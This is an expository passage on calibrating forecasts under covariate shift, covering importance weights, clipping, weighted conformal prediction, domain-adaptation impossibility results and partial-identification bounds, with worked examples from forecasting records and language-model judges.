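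Overlap can hold even if a common kind of target question is extremely rare in the source. Suppose 10 of 1,000 resolved questions are of a kind that makes up half the target. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size is about 40. If one of them had resolved the other way, the estimated frequency would move by five percentage points. This happens in practice with long forecast horizons. Grilo could score only eight five-year forecasts, and reweighting them can't add evidence.

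Classifier errors do the most damage at high probabilities. With equal numbers of source and target questions, a probability of 95% gives a weight of 19, and 99% gives a weight of 99. Pampari and Ermon note that a classifier trained on limited data can rely on accidental features and become overconfident. Suppose the classifier in the A and B example doubles all its log-odds, and so gives B questions a 93% probability of being open instead of 78%. This squares the weights, and the weighted share of yes falls to 40%, close to the result for B alone. Taking the square root of each weight would undo this error. The power that Wang and colleagues use can therefore correct an overconfident classifier, but it distorts the weights if the classifier was already calibrated.

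Omitted features are harder to detect. Suppose half of the resolved B questions have an official deadline and come true 60% of the time, while the other half have none and come true 20% of the time. If only a tenth of the B questions in the target have a deadline, B questions there come true 24% of the time, and the overall frequency is about 30%. Weights based only on A and B still give an estimate of 44%. Checking the effective sample size and the classifier's calibration would not reveal the error, because the sample size is still 307 and the classifier may be perfectly calibrated for the features it has.

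Recording the deadlines corrects the estimate, but the B questions without a deadline now need a weight of 6.5, and the effective sample size falls to 188. Features unrelated to the outcome can also reduce the effective sample size, without improving the estimate. For example, if open questions have longer descriptions than resolved ones, a classifier will use the length to separate them, and the weights will become more extreme.

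### Clipping the weights

A common way to control extreme weights is to *clip* them, replacing every weight above a chosen limit with the limit. Clipping makes the estimate less noisy but pulls it toward the unweighted record. The table shows both effects for the 1,000 questions of kinds A and B, along with the effect of taking square roots.

| Weights | Estimated share of yes | Bias (points) | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
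|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 44.0% | 0 | 307 | 2.8 |
| Clipped at 2 | 46.7% | 2.7 | 355 | 2.6 |
| Clipped at 1 | 51.4% | 7.4 | 465 | 2.3 |
| Square roots | 54.6% | 10.6 | 560 | 2.1 |
| None | 70.0% | 26.0 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Clipping the weights at 2 is not worthwhile here, because it reduces the standard error by about 0.2 points but adds 2.7 points of bias. With only 20 resolved questions in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 20 points with the exact weights and about 19 with the clipped ones, so the same bias would be worth accepting.

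The best limit depends on the size of the record and the severity of the shift, and Wang and colleagues consider it hard to set in advance. The effective sample size is easy to calculate from the weights, but the bias is hard to estimate because that requires comparing the clipped result with the unclipped one, which the analyst already distrusted. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the same trade-off when weights are raised to a power. It criticizes choosing a single power and ignoring the uncertainty in that choice, and proposes averaging over models with different degrees of correction.

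### Results from 2026 and tests on language models

Recent work has not settled how to estimate good weights. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that weighted methods still overestimate accuracy on the target, which hides overconfidence and leads to a poor choice of temperature. It also criticizes these methods for using the target data only to train the classifier.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) avoids density ratios, so it has no weights that could become extremely large. It relies on the fact that calibration carries over if, at each forecast level, the true probabilities have the same average in the source and the target. The method adds a second output to the model that estimates the probability of each answer from the features, then trains the model to make the two estimated averages agree. But the second output learns only from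 source answers. If its estimates were right for every target question, they would already be the conditionally calibrated forecasts we want. The method needs only the averages to be right, but nobody can check that without target answers.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) instead adjusts one model's probabilities on the target questions by comparing them with a second model's. The problem then becomes whether the second model is calibrated on those questions.

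The most direct evidence on language models comes from Afrin and Shihab's *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026). They tested thirteen language models as judges, mostly small open ones, on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and writing code. Each judge stated a probability that another model's answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab then recalibrated those probabilities on one task and applied the result to another. Weighting worked in artificial shifts where they had built in the right answer. It failed between the real tasks, which they attribute to representing the text for the classifier as weighted counts of words and word pairs. The test was hard because the classifier had 24 source texts and 16 target texts to learn from, and mathematics problems share so little vocabulary with programming tasks that overlap is itself doubtful.

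A few answers from the target proved more useful. Platt scaling fitted on the source task had a harm rate of 0.34, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the target had a harm rate of 0.09. For questions that are expensive but possible to settle, such as whether a software patch introduced a weakness, this suggests running a small random audit before working on elaborate weights. Such an audit isn't possible for questions about the population in 2126, because no answers are available yet.

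## Weighted conformal prediction

Many forecasting questions ask for a number, such as next year's inflation rate. A forecaster can answer with an interval, and her 90% intervals are calibrated if 90% of them contain the true value. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds such intervals from a record of past errors. Its weighted version corrects for covariate shift and can return an infinite interval as a warning that the record contains too little relevant evidence. Weighted temperature scaling provides no such warning.

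### Intervals from past errors

The most common form is *split* conformal prediction, which calibrates on questions that were not used to build the forecasting method. Let α be the accepted share of misses, so α = 0.1 for a 90% interval, and let n be the number of calibration questions.

1. Build the forecasting method without looking at the calibration questions.
2. For each calibration question, take the absolute difference between the forecast and the true value.
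3. Sort these errors and find the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new question, give the interval from forecast − q to forecast + q.

With 99 past inflation forecasts and a 90% target, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.5 percentage points and the new forecast is 3%, the interval runs from 1.5% to 4.5%.

The method relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 questions, old and new, is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the interval contains the true value. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the general guarantee as

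P(the interval contains the new answer) ≥ 1 − α

for any forecasting method and any number of calibration questions. A poor forecaster gets wide intervals, but they still contain the answer often enough. If there are only eight past questions, step 3 asks for the ninth smallest of eight errors, and the convention is to set q to infinity.

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the intervals contain the answer for every question of kind A but only 60% of questions of kind B. With 75% A and 25% B, overall coverage is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 90%. If the target set is 10% A and 90% B, coverage falls to 64%.

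### Adding the weights

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the errors with the density ratio w. Each past question i gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new))

and the new question gets the share

p_new = w(x_new) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new))

To find q, the method adds up the shares of the past errors, starting with the smallest error, and stops at the error where the total reaches at least 1 − α. The new question's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, which is the most cautious assumption. If the past shares never reach 1 − α, q is infinite too. When all the weights are equal, every share is 1 / (n + 1) and the method is the same as ordinary conformal prediction.

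If we knew all n + 1 questions and their answers but not which question was new, then without a shift each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each question's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, because a kind of question that is more common in the target is more likely to have come from there. The new error therefore behaves like a draw from the weighted errors, which is why the method works.

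The theorem promises coverage of at least 1 − α under these conditions:

- The past questions are independent draws from the source, and the new one is an independent draw from the target.
- Covariate shift and overlap hold.
- The weights are correct, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in the shares.

It needs no assumption about the quality of the forecasts or the form of the relationship between features and outcomes.

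Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, each with five features, such as frequency and air speed. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data and calibrated on another quarter. They drew a shifted test set from the remaining half by favouring certain values of two features, so they knew the true weights.

| Test set | Method | Average coverage (target 90%) |
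|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

They estimated the weights with two classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, and both gave 91.0% coverage. Weighted coverage varied more between repetitions, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size. The random forest also sometimes produced much longer intervals. The test was favourable because resampling guarantees covariate shift and the weights are fairly easy to estimate with five features.

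### When the interval becomes infinite

Suppose each of 99 past questions has weight 1, the new question has weight w, and the target coverage is 90%. The past errors then have 99 / (99 + w) of the total weight, which is at least 90% only if w is at most 11.

| Weight of the new question | Its share | Error used as q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90th smallest |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest |
| 10 | 9.2% | 99th smallest (the largest) |
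| 11 | 10.0% | 99th smallest (the largest) |
| 12 | 10.8% | Infinite |

In general, a 90% interval becomes infinite when the new question's weight exceeds a ninth of the past questions' total weight. Questions of that kind are then so much more common in the target than in the source that the past questions can't support a finite interval. If the weights are right, an infinite interval therefore indicates weak overlap between source and target for that particular question.

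The warning disappears if the estimated weight is too small. If the true weight is 50 but the classifier estimates it as 2, the method uses the 91st smallest error. The interval is then hardly wider than it would be without any shift, although no finite interval is justified by the record. This can easily happen if the classifier lacks the feature that distinguishes the new question. For example, a classifier that uses topic but not horizon may give a question about the population in 2126 the same weight as one about next year's population.

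Capping the weights can also hide the problem. In the airfoil experiment, the random forest sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case came from the test set, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probability at 0.99, which limits the weight to 99. With 1,000 past questions of weight 1, an interval becomes infinite only if the new question's weight exceeds 111, so this cap would prevent any infinite intervals.

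### Yes-or-no questions

For a yes-or-no question, the method returns the set of answers whose error is at most q. If the forecast is f, yes has an error of 1 − f and no has an error of f. With q = 0.6, a forecast of 95% gives {yes}, because yes has an error of 0.05 and no has an error of 0.95. An infinite q gives {yes, no}.

The flat 70% forecaster gets the prediction set {yes, no} for every question even without a shift. Her errors are 0.3 on the 70% of questions that resolve yes and 0.7 on the rest, so covering 90% of all questions requires q = 0.7, which admits both answers.

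For questions of kind C, which never resolve, {yes, no} is the only safe set. Let r be the unknown share of C questions whose answer is yes. The set {yes} contains the answer with probability r, and {no} with probability 1 − r. One of them reaches 90% only if r is at least 90% or at most 10%, and the record is compatible with any r. The set {yes, no} always contains the answer, but it gives no probability. If a guardrail returned {harm, no harm} for every proposed action, its operator could block or allow them all, but would have no basis for treating one action differently from another.

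### Coverage for a particular question

The 90% is an average over questions, as in the example with full coverage for A and 60% for B. It is also an average over finite and infinite intervals. An infinite interval always contains the answer, so if half of the target questions get one, the guarantee still holds when only 80% of the finite intervals contain the answer.

Coverage for each kind of question would be better, and it would hold under any covariate shift, much as conditional calibration does. When there are only a few kinds, one can get it by computing a separate q for each kind. A kind with no past questions gets an infinite interval. In Grilo's Metaculus data, the eight scorable five-year forecasts would be one too few for a 90% set, so the set for a new five-year question would always be {yes, no}.

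If the features vary continuously, this approach fails because no two questions are exactly alike. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method which guarantees 90% coverage at every value of the features, whatever the distribution, must give an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time. As in Barber's result on true probabilities, the proof compares two worlds whose records nearly always look alike. The second world is the same as the real one except that, very rarely, a question with some chosen features x turns up and its answer is some chosen y, however absurd. The method must cover y at x in the second world, so it must include y nearly as often in the real one. The same holds for every other value of y. The result applies even when the real distribution is smooth and simple, because the method cannot verify that it is.

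### Coverage from a particular record

The guarantee also averages over all the records the analyst might have had. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, study *training-conditional* coverage, meaning the coverage given one actual record. With 99 independent questions, no shift and no tied errors, the coverage of a nominal 90% interval has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between records and usually lies between about 83% and 95%. Weighting widens this spread, as Pournaderi and Xiang show on four public datasets. They also prove a bound on the shortfall in coverage, but it contains an unknown constant, so an analyst can't use it to certify a given interval.

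*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) removes that constant. In Pournaderi's tests on simulated and real data, the uncorrected weighted method fell short of its target for about 45% to 60% of calibration samples, depending on the test. His version leaves out the new question's weight, so its intervals can be slightly narrower than those of Tibshirani and colleagues.

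His remedy is to aim higher. The analyst chooses an acceptable chance δ of an unlucky record, calculates a margin γ, and takes the weighted quantile at 1 − α + γ instead of 1 − α. At least 1 − δ of all records then give coverage of 1 − α or better. If γ is α or more, the method returns every possible answer. For large records, the margin is roughly

γ ≈ √(2σ² ln(1 / δ) / m), with σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)αW

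where m is the number of calibration questions and K² is the average squared weight in the source. W is the average weight among the target questions with the largest weights, counting only the top share α of them.

Using W in place of the largest weight matters when extreme weights are rare. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. Its weight is about 21, but with α = 5%, W is 5.2. For δ = 5%, his full formula raises the level from 95% to about 97.8% with 2,000 calibration cases, and to about 95.9% with 20,000. In his simulation, the resulting intervals were 23% and 5% wider than the uncorrected ones. With 500 cases, the formula adds more than five points, which takes the level above 100%, so the method would return every possible answer.

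No rule that sets a single error threshold can fully avoid the loss of precision that comes with uneven weights. Pournaderi proves that, for any such rule, there is some distribution on which coverage misses its target by an amount proportional to √(K²α(1 − α) / m) once the record is large enough, where m / K² is approximately the effective sample size.

The certificate requires correct weights with a known upper limit. With estimated weights, the permitted miss rate rises from α to α + Δ, where Δ measures how far the estimated weights distort the distribution of errors. In one simulation with a well-chosen classifier, Δ was at most half a percentage point, but Pournaderi could calculate Δ only because he had built the target himself. He notes that the true target and the one implied by the estimated weights would produce identical calibration data, so a method that uses only those data and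 the estimated weights can't distinguish them. Other conformal methods allow for an unknown shift by widening the intervals, but they require an assumption about how large the shift can be.

### Predicting only where the record overlaps

*KMM-CP* handles weak overlap by leaving some cases unanswered. It uses *kernel mean matching*, which chooses weights directly, without a classifier. The weights are chosen so that many functions of the features have the same averages in the weighted record as in the target. Each weight is capped at a fixed limit, which was 30 in the experiments.

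The selective version also gives each target case a selection value between 0 and 1. An optimiser chooses these values and the weights together, and must keep a minimum share of the cases. The method then drops the cases with low values, repeats the matching on the rest, and gives prediction sets only for the cases it kept.

The tests used five datasets on the properties of drug-like molecules. The target in each was the 15% of molecules whose chemical structures were furthest from the centre of the dataset. The table shows the average gap between promised and actual coverage, in percentage points, for promised levels from 50% to 90%.

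| Property | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel matching | Selective kernel matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Crosses the blood–brain barrier | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Toxic to the heart | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Inhibits HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Selection had the smallest gap on all five, but it made no prediction for half of the target molecules. Its coverage claim applies only to the half it kept, so part of the improvement may come from dropping difficult cases. Abstaining can be reasonable in drug discovery, where a laboratory can test other molecules or measure the difficult ones. It is less useful for long-range forecasting, because the questions least like the record are often why someone asked for a forecast.

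The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than that of Tibshirani and colleagues. It ensures the right coverage only in the limit, as the matching becomes perfect and the effective sample size grows without bound. For a finite record, the coverage error has a bound that holds with a chosen probability. At 95% probability, with perfect matching and an effective sample size of 307, that bound is still 36 percentage points.

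Selection doesn't test whether overlap is adequate, either. The experiments kept half of the molecules in every dataset, whatever the overlap, and the gap of 21 points for the blood–brain barrier suggests that half was too many there. The method also leaves out the new case's weight when it calculates q, so q is always finite. If only a tenth of the target questions resembled anything in the record, a rule that keeps half would still give prediction sets for many questions that resembled nothing in it, and the analyst would not get an infinite interval as a warning.

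## Why the guarantees fail without overlap

Weighted conformal prediction can return an infinite interval for a question unlike anything in the record. The following argument shows that no method can guarantee a more useful result without an assumption that cannot be tested against the record.

1. Unresolvable questions never enter the record.
2. Whatever makes them unresolvable, such as a horizon of a century, is one of their features or goes along with one.
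3. For all the record shows, the outcome may depend on that feature.
4. Therefore two worlds can agree on every resolved question and differ on every unresolvable one.

Unresolvable questions are absent from the record by definition, but their features may still overlap with those of resolved questions. For example, if auditors choose 200 of 10,000 software patches by lottery and search them, the results support forecasts about the 9,800 that nobody audited. A guardrail, by contrast, blocks patches because of their features, so the blocked patches may differ from those in the record.

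The claim about outcomes is only that the feature might make a difference. To deny this, someone would need to know from a source other than the record that it doesn't.

### Two worlds with the same record

Take the record of 1,000 resolved questions again, with 600 of 750 A questions and 100 of 250 B questions coming true. In one world, questions of kind C come true 5% of the time, and in the other 95% of the time. A and B behave identically in both worlds, so the probability of this exact sequence of answers is

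0.8^600 × 0.2^150 × 0.4^100 × 0.6^150

in either world. The frequency for C doesn't appear in it. A million more resolved questions would multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

Any method that works from the record and the features of the target questions must therefore give C the same forecast f in both worlds. Its errors satisfy

|f − 0.05| + |f − 0.95| ≥ 0.90

so in at least one world the forecast is off by 45 percentage points or more. A forecast of 50% is off by 45 points in both, while the flat forecaster's 70% is off by 65 points in one and 25 in the other.

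Bayesian reasoning has the same problem. Someone who thought the two worlds equally probable before seeing the record will still think so afterwards. She could learn about C from A if she already believed that the two kinds tend to be correlated, but her conclusion would then depend on that belief.

Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either. Since the source has no C questions, both worlds satisfy it.

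Reweighting ignores any part of the target that is missing from the record, and the error is easy to miss. Suppose the target is 20% A, 20% B and 60% C. The density ratio is 0.27 for A and 0.8 for B, but it is undefined for C, because the record contains no C. The weighted record therefore gives a yes share of 60%, as if the target were half A and half B. The true share is 27% in one world and 81% in the other. The correct weights average 0.4 over the record instead of 1, and the shortfall of 0.6 equals the share of the target that is missing from the record. Analysts commonly rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this warning sign.

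The calibration theorem for known weights doesn't apply here, because it needs a finite upper limit on the weights. Gupta and colleagues call the covariate shift problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and can behave arbitrarily badly.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

In machine learning, this problem belongs to *domain adaptation*, where a *domain* is a set of cases together with the way their answers depend on their features. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be a collection of rules, each of which answers yes or no from a question's features. Apart from sampling error, every rule in H satisfies

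target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of resolved questions that the rule gets wrong. The *divergence*, d, measures how much the two domains differ, using the rules in H. Two rules may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the largest such difference for any pair is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates for any single rule in H, as in Stavropoulos's bound.

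The proof compares our rule with that best joint rule. On the target, our rule's error is at most the joint rule's error plus the share of questions on which the two disagree. That share is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source, where it is at most the sum of the two rules' errors. Combining these limits gives the bound. With a source error of 10%, ½d of 15% and λ of 5%, the target error is at most 30%.

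An analyst can estimate the divergence without any answers by training a classifier to tell source questions from target questions. The classifier must sort questions by whether two rules in H disagree on them. If the best such classifier mislabels 10% of each set, ½d is 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80. If it makes no mistakes, ½d is 1 and the error bound is at least 100%, which every rule satisfies.

A difference in horizon can easily produce this result. Suppose every resolved question had a horizon under ten years and every target question has one over fifty. The rules "always answer no" and "answer yes if the horizon exceeds fifty years, otherwise no" then agree on every resolved question but disagree on every target question, so the record gives no reason to prefer either rule.

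As before, λ depends on the target's answers, so an analyst can only assume its value for questions that never resolve. Ben-David and colleagues use λ to judge whether adaptation is feasible, since a large λ means that no rule in H does well on both domains.

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a simpler bound for covariate shift: the target error is at most the source error multiplied by the largest ratio of target density to source density. For the target of 10% A and 90% B, that ratio is 3.6, so a rule that is wrong on 5% of the source would be wrong on at most 18% of the target. The rule "always yes" is wrong on 30% of the source and 56% of the target, but its bound is 108%, which is useless. Without overlap, the largest ratio is infinite.

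Both results concern wrong yes-or-no answers. They don't bound calibration error, since a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on questions that nobody can answer reliably. But a similar bound for calibration is easy to derive. Suppose a forecaster is marginally calibrated on the source and covariate shift holds. Among the questions that received forecast a, let V be the largest difference between the shares of the source and of the target that fall in any one group (the *total variation distance*). Then

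|P_T(Y = 1 | f = a) − a| ≤ V × (π_max − π_min)

where π_max and π_min are the highest and lowest true probabilities among those questions. When the flat forecaster's mix changes from 75% A to 10% A, V is 0.65 and the probabilities range from 0.40 to 0.80. The bound is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, which is exactly how far the share of yes answers fell, from 70% to 44%. If no kind of question occurs in both sets, V is 1. The record also places no limits on the true probabilities in the target, so their range could be as wide as 0 to 1. The bound then permits any error.

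### Impossibility theorems

A vacuous bound doesn't prove that transfer is impossible, because another method might have a better bound. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) rule this out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The earlier bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for transfer. The theorems show that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition, whatever the method and however long the record.

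To show that λ matters, they place questions at evenly spaced points on a line. The resolved questions occupy the odd-numbered points, and all have the answer no. The target questions occupy the even-numbered points. H contains only threshold rules, which give yes below some point and no above it. Every stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of each set, so the divergence is close to zero. In one world the target answers are all no, and in the other they are all yes. Any method's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, whatever answers it gives. So for every method, there is a world in which its error rate is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. The example also shows that a small divergence doesn't imply overlap, since the two sets share no points.

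Their construction for the divergence is closer to a long-range forecaster's position. In a version with round numbers, resolved questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their answers are yes up to 0.97, no from there to 0.99, and yes again in the last 1%. The target questions all lie in that last 1%, at points between the resolved ones, and their answers are either all yes or all no. The rule "always yes" is wrong on 2% of the resolved questions, and "yes below 0.97, no above" is wrong on 1%. In either case, one of these rules is perfect on the target, so λ is at most 2%. A forecaster could know that an almost perfect rule exists and still be unable to tell which one it is.

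Reweighting the record toward the target would put most of the weight on the last 1%, where the resolved answers are all yes, and so would select "always yes". That rule is right about every target question in one world and wrong about every one in the other. Ignoring the target and choosing the rule with the best record gives the opposite result in each world.

A very small amount of overlap doesn't change much. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the same failures would occur if each missing point had a very small probability in the source. A record of realistic length would almost never contain those points.

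Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that domain adaptation can be hard even with substantial overlap. Suppose an analyst knows that the target answers are either all yes or all no, that covariate shift holds, and that no density ratio exceeds 2. A single target answer would tell her which, but without one, the number of resolved and target questions she needs grows with the square root of the number of possible kinds of question. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives a version with explicit constants. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds of question, and she needs at least about 850 questions in total to guarantee even a modest result (an error rate and a chance of failure that add up to 25%). With 30 features, she needs at least about 27,000.

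In one case that meets these conditions, half of all kinds of question have the answer yes and half have the answer no, in no recognisable pattern. The record draws on both halves, but the target draws on only one. A resolved question gives information about the target only if a question of the same kind appears in the target sample. This is unlikely in small samples, for the same reason that two people in a small group rarely share a birthday.

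*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) criticises worst-case results such as these for giving too much weight to hard but rare cases. It instead assumes that the learner knows the probability of each combination of source, target and answers, and it measures the learner's average error over all of them. The best method is then to give whichever answer is more probable given the data. If the record implies a 90% probability that the answer to a C question is no, answering no is wrong 10% of the time on average. If the probability is 50%, either answer is wrong half the time.

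This seems a fair description of how sensible people treat unfamiliar questions, and it explains why they needn't worry equally about every conceivable world. But Dong and colleagues also note that even with unlimited data, a learner can find out the answers only for the kinds of question that the source contains. The 90% therefore has to come from what the learner believed about how C relates to A and B, and two people with the same record may reasonably disagree about that.

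According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), guarantees require either overlap or a known parametric form for how answers depend on features. For example, if the log-odds of a yes answer were known to change linearly with the horizon, accurate frequencies at two short horizons would determine the frequency at a hundred years. But data from short horizons can't show that the relationship stays linear at longer ones.

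### Coarser and learned features

Whether overlap holds depends on how the analyst describes the questions. If the analyst leaves out the time horizon, the question about 2126 is just another population question, and the record contains many of them. The density ratio is then finite again, and all the earlier methods work. This is the most serious objection to the no-overlap argument, because forecasters routinely group unlike questions and often do well.

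Dropping a feature does restore overlap, but it changes what covariate shift means. Write Z for the coarser features. The methods now need two conditions:

overlap: P_S(z) > 0 wherever P_T(z) > 0

sufficiency: P_S(Y = 1 | z) = P_T(Y = 1 | z)

Suppose C questions differ from A questions only in their horizon. If we leave out horizon, C questions count as A questions and receive a forecast of 80%. That forecast is 75 percentage points too high in one world and 15 too low in the other. The effective sample size and the classifier's results look equally good in both worlds.

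Discarding features makes overlap easier to satisfy and usually makes sufficiency less plausible. If an analyst uses no features, overlap is perfect, but assuming sufficiency means assuming that the target questions come true 70% of the time just because the resolved ones did. If she records every detail, sufficiency is plausible, but overlap fails because no two questions are alike. She can check overlap from the features alone, while checking sufficiency requires answers to the target questions. If she found that horizon made no difference between one month and one year, that would be some evidence for ignoring it, but the evidence would come only from horizons of up to a year.

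Long descriptions create this dilemma even if the two sets differ only slightly on each feature. Suppose each of 30 unrelated yes-or-no features is present in 40% of the resolved questions and 60% of the target questions. Every combination occurs in both sets, so overlap holds. But the average squared weight is

(0.4 × 1.5² + 0.6 × 0.667²)^30 ≈ 102

which reduces the effective sample size to about 1% of the record. The 2,337 resolved questions in Grilo's Metaculus data would be worth about 23. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a target that the source doesn't cover as typical of modern high-dimensional problems.

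One response is to train a neural network to find the coarser features. The network has to find an *invariant representation*, a description under which source and target look the same, while still answering the source questions correctly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a short example in which a network meets both goals perfectly and still answers every target question wrong.

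In their example, source questions are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the answer is yes above −½. Target questions are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the answer is yes below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" gets every question right. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they overlap completely. But the source answer is now yes in the upper half, and the target answer is yes in the lower half. Any rule must be wrong about one of the sets at every point, so a rule that gets every source question right gets every target question wrong.

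In the earlier bound, the new representation reduces the divergence to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1, and the analyst sees only the drop in divergence.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that invariant representations force errors whenever the share of yes answers differs between the sets. Calibration has the same problem, because if a representation makes the two sets look identical, any forecast based on it has the same average in both. Suppose the answer is yes for 70% of the resolved questions and 5% of the target questions. An average forecast of 70% is right for the resolved questions but 65 points too high for the target questions, and with any other average the two errors still add up to at least 65 points.

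Learned features can still help. Park and colleagues used them to improve calibration on some pairs of digit collections, and could tell which pairs had improved because they had the labels. Urner allows that a learner can adapt between domains with nothing in common if it already knows how to map one onto the other. A demographer who treats a century as ten successive decades is using such a map. Its accuracy has to be judged from demographic evidence, because the calibration record doesn't measure it.

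### Questions that are merely late

Some questions gain overlap with time. Three-year questions will have a density ratio relative to ForecastBench's record of resolved questions only after July 2027, when its three-year forecasts from July 2024 come due. Hundred-year questions will gain overlap in the same way after 2126 if enough forecasts survive. Waiting will not create overlap for the question about the blocked software patch.

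Even for late questions, overlap depends on leaving out the calendar date. A forecaster knows the date of every question, and no resolved question is about next year. Anyone who applies a track record to the future assumes that questions which differ only in their date come true equally often. That assumption fails the overlap test as badly as the one about horizon does. People accept it for short-range questions because each year's results show whether the previous years' record carried over. A forecaster whose calibration breaks down in 2027 can find out by 2028. Someone who relies on a hundred-year forecast today makes the same kind of assumption, but nobody can check it until 2126.

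## Bounds on calibration error without overlap

A record of A and B questions cannot determine how often C questions come true, but it can limit the possible rate for a target set in which only some questions are of kind C. Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data and assumptions give a range for a quantity rather than a single value. The drug trial that left a patient's chance of recovery anywhere from 27% to 100% was an example.

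### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski introduced the best-known bounds of this kind in 1989. Molinari (2020) retells his example in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and want to know what share will have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of the sample. Suppose they find 80%, and half of those have a home. The overall share could then be anywhere from 40%, if none of the missing people has a home, to 60%, if all of them do.

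The same calculation works for forecasts. Among the target questions that received forecast a, let m be the share whose kind occurs in the record, and let s be the share of those that come true, which reweighting can estimate. Then

m × s ≤ P_T(Y = 1 | f = a) ≤ m × s + (1 − m)

Suppose the flat 70% forecaster faces a target of 10% A, 40% B and 50% C. Kinds A and B contribute 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 24 percentage points of yes answers, and C contributes anything from 0 to 50, so the share that comes true lies between 24% and 74%. Her forecast could be anywhere from four points too low to 46 points too high. The single forecast for all these questions that minimizes the worst possible error is 49%, which would be off by at most 25 points.

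The Brier score has bounds too. Hers would be between 0.19 and 0.39 on this target, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

The range for the yes share is 50 points wide because half of the target questions are of kind C. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) derives a similar result for medical and social treatments, where the width is proportional to the size of the group without overlap. Such bounds are useful if that group is small. The range would be five points wide if 5% of the questions were of kind C, but it would run from 0% to 100% if all of them were.

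Resolving more questions reduces only the sampling noise, which adds about 2.4 points of uncertainty at each end of the range with 1,000 resolved questions and almost nothing with a million. The range itself stays 50 points wide. Molinari stresses that only a different and better type of data can narrow it, which here means answers to some C questions. The calculation also assumes covariate shift on A and B. If the rates for A and B could also change freely, the bounds would again be 0% and 100%.

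For questions with numerical answers, the average error has no upper bound if a missing error could be arbitrarily large, but the median error can still be bounded. If the outcomes of 80% of the questions are observed, the median error over all the questions lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the observed errors, whatever the errors on the other 20%. This holds even if the 80% are not a random sample.

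### Narrowing the range

In partial identification, an analyst starts with the range that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows it. Suppose the analyst assumes that C's rate is within 20 points of B's. Then C questions come true between 20% and 60% of the time, and the range for the whole target shrinks to 34–54%. Under that assumption, the forecaster's 70% is at least 16 points too high, even though nobody has seen the answer to any C question. If the assumption is wrong, the range may be wrong too. For example, if C questions actually come true 5% of the time, the true share is 26.5%, which lies outside the range.

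A *smoothness* assumption gives such a limit a more general form. It restricts how fast the probability of yes can change as questions become less alike:

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here d is a measure of distance between questions, such as the difference in their horizons, and L is the largest change allowed per unit of distance. For a question x unlike any in the record, this implies

largest π(xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ) ≤ π(x) ≤ smallest π(xⱼ) + L × d(x, xⱼ)

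where j runs over the resolved kinds. Each resolved kind sets a limit on x, and the limit loosens with distance.

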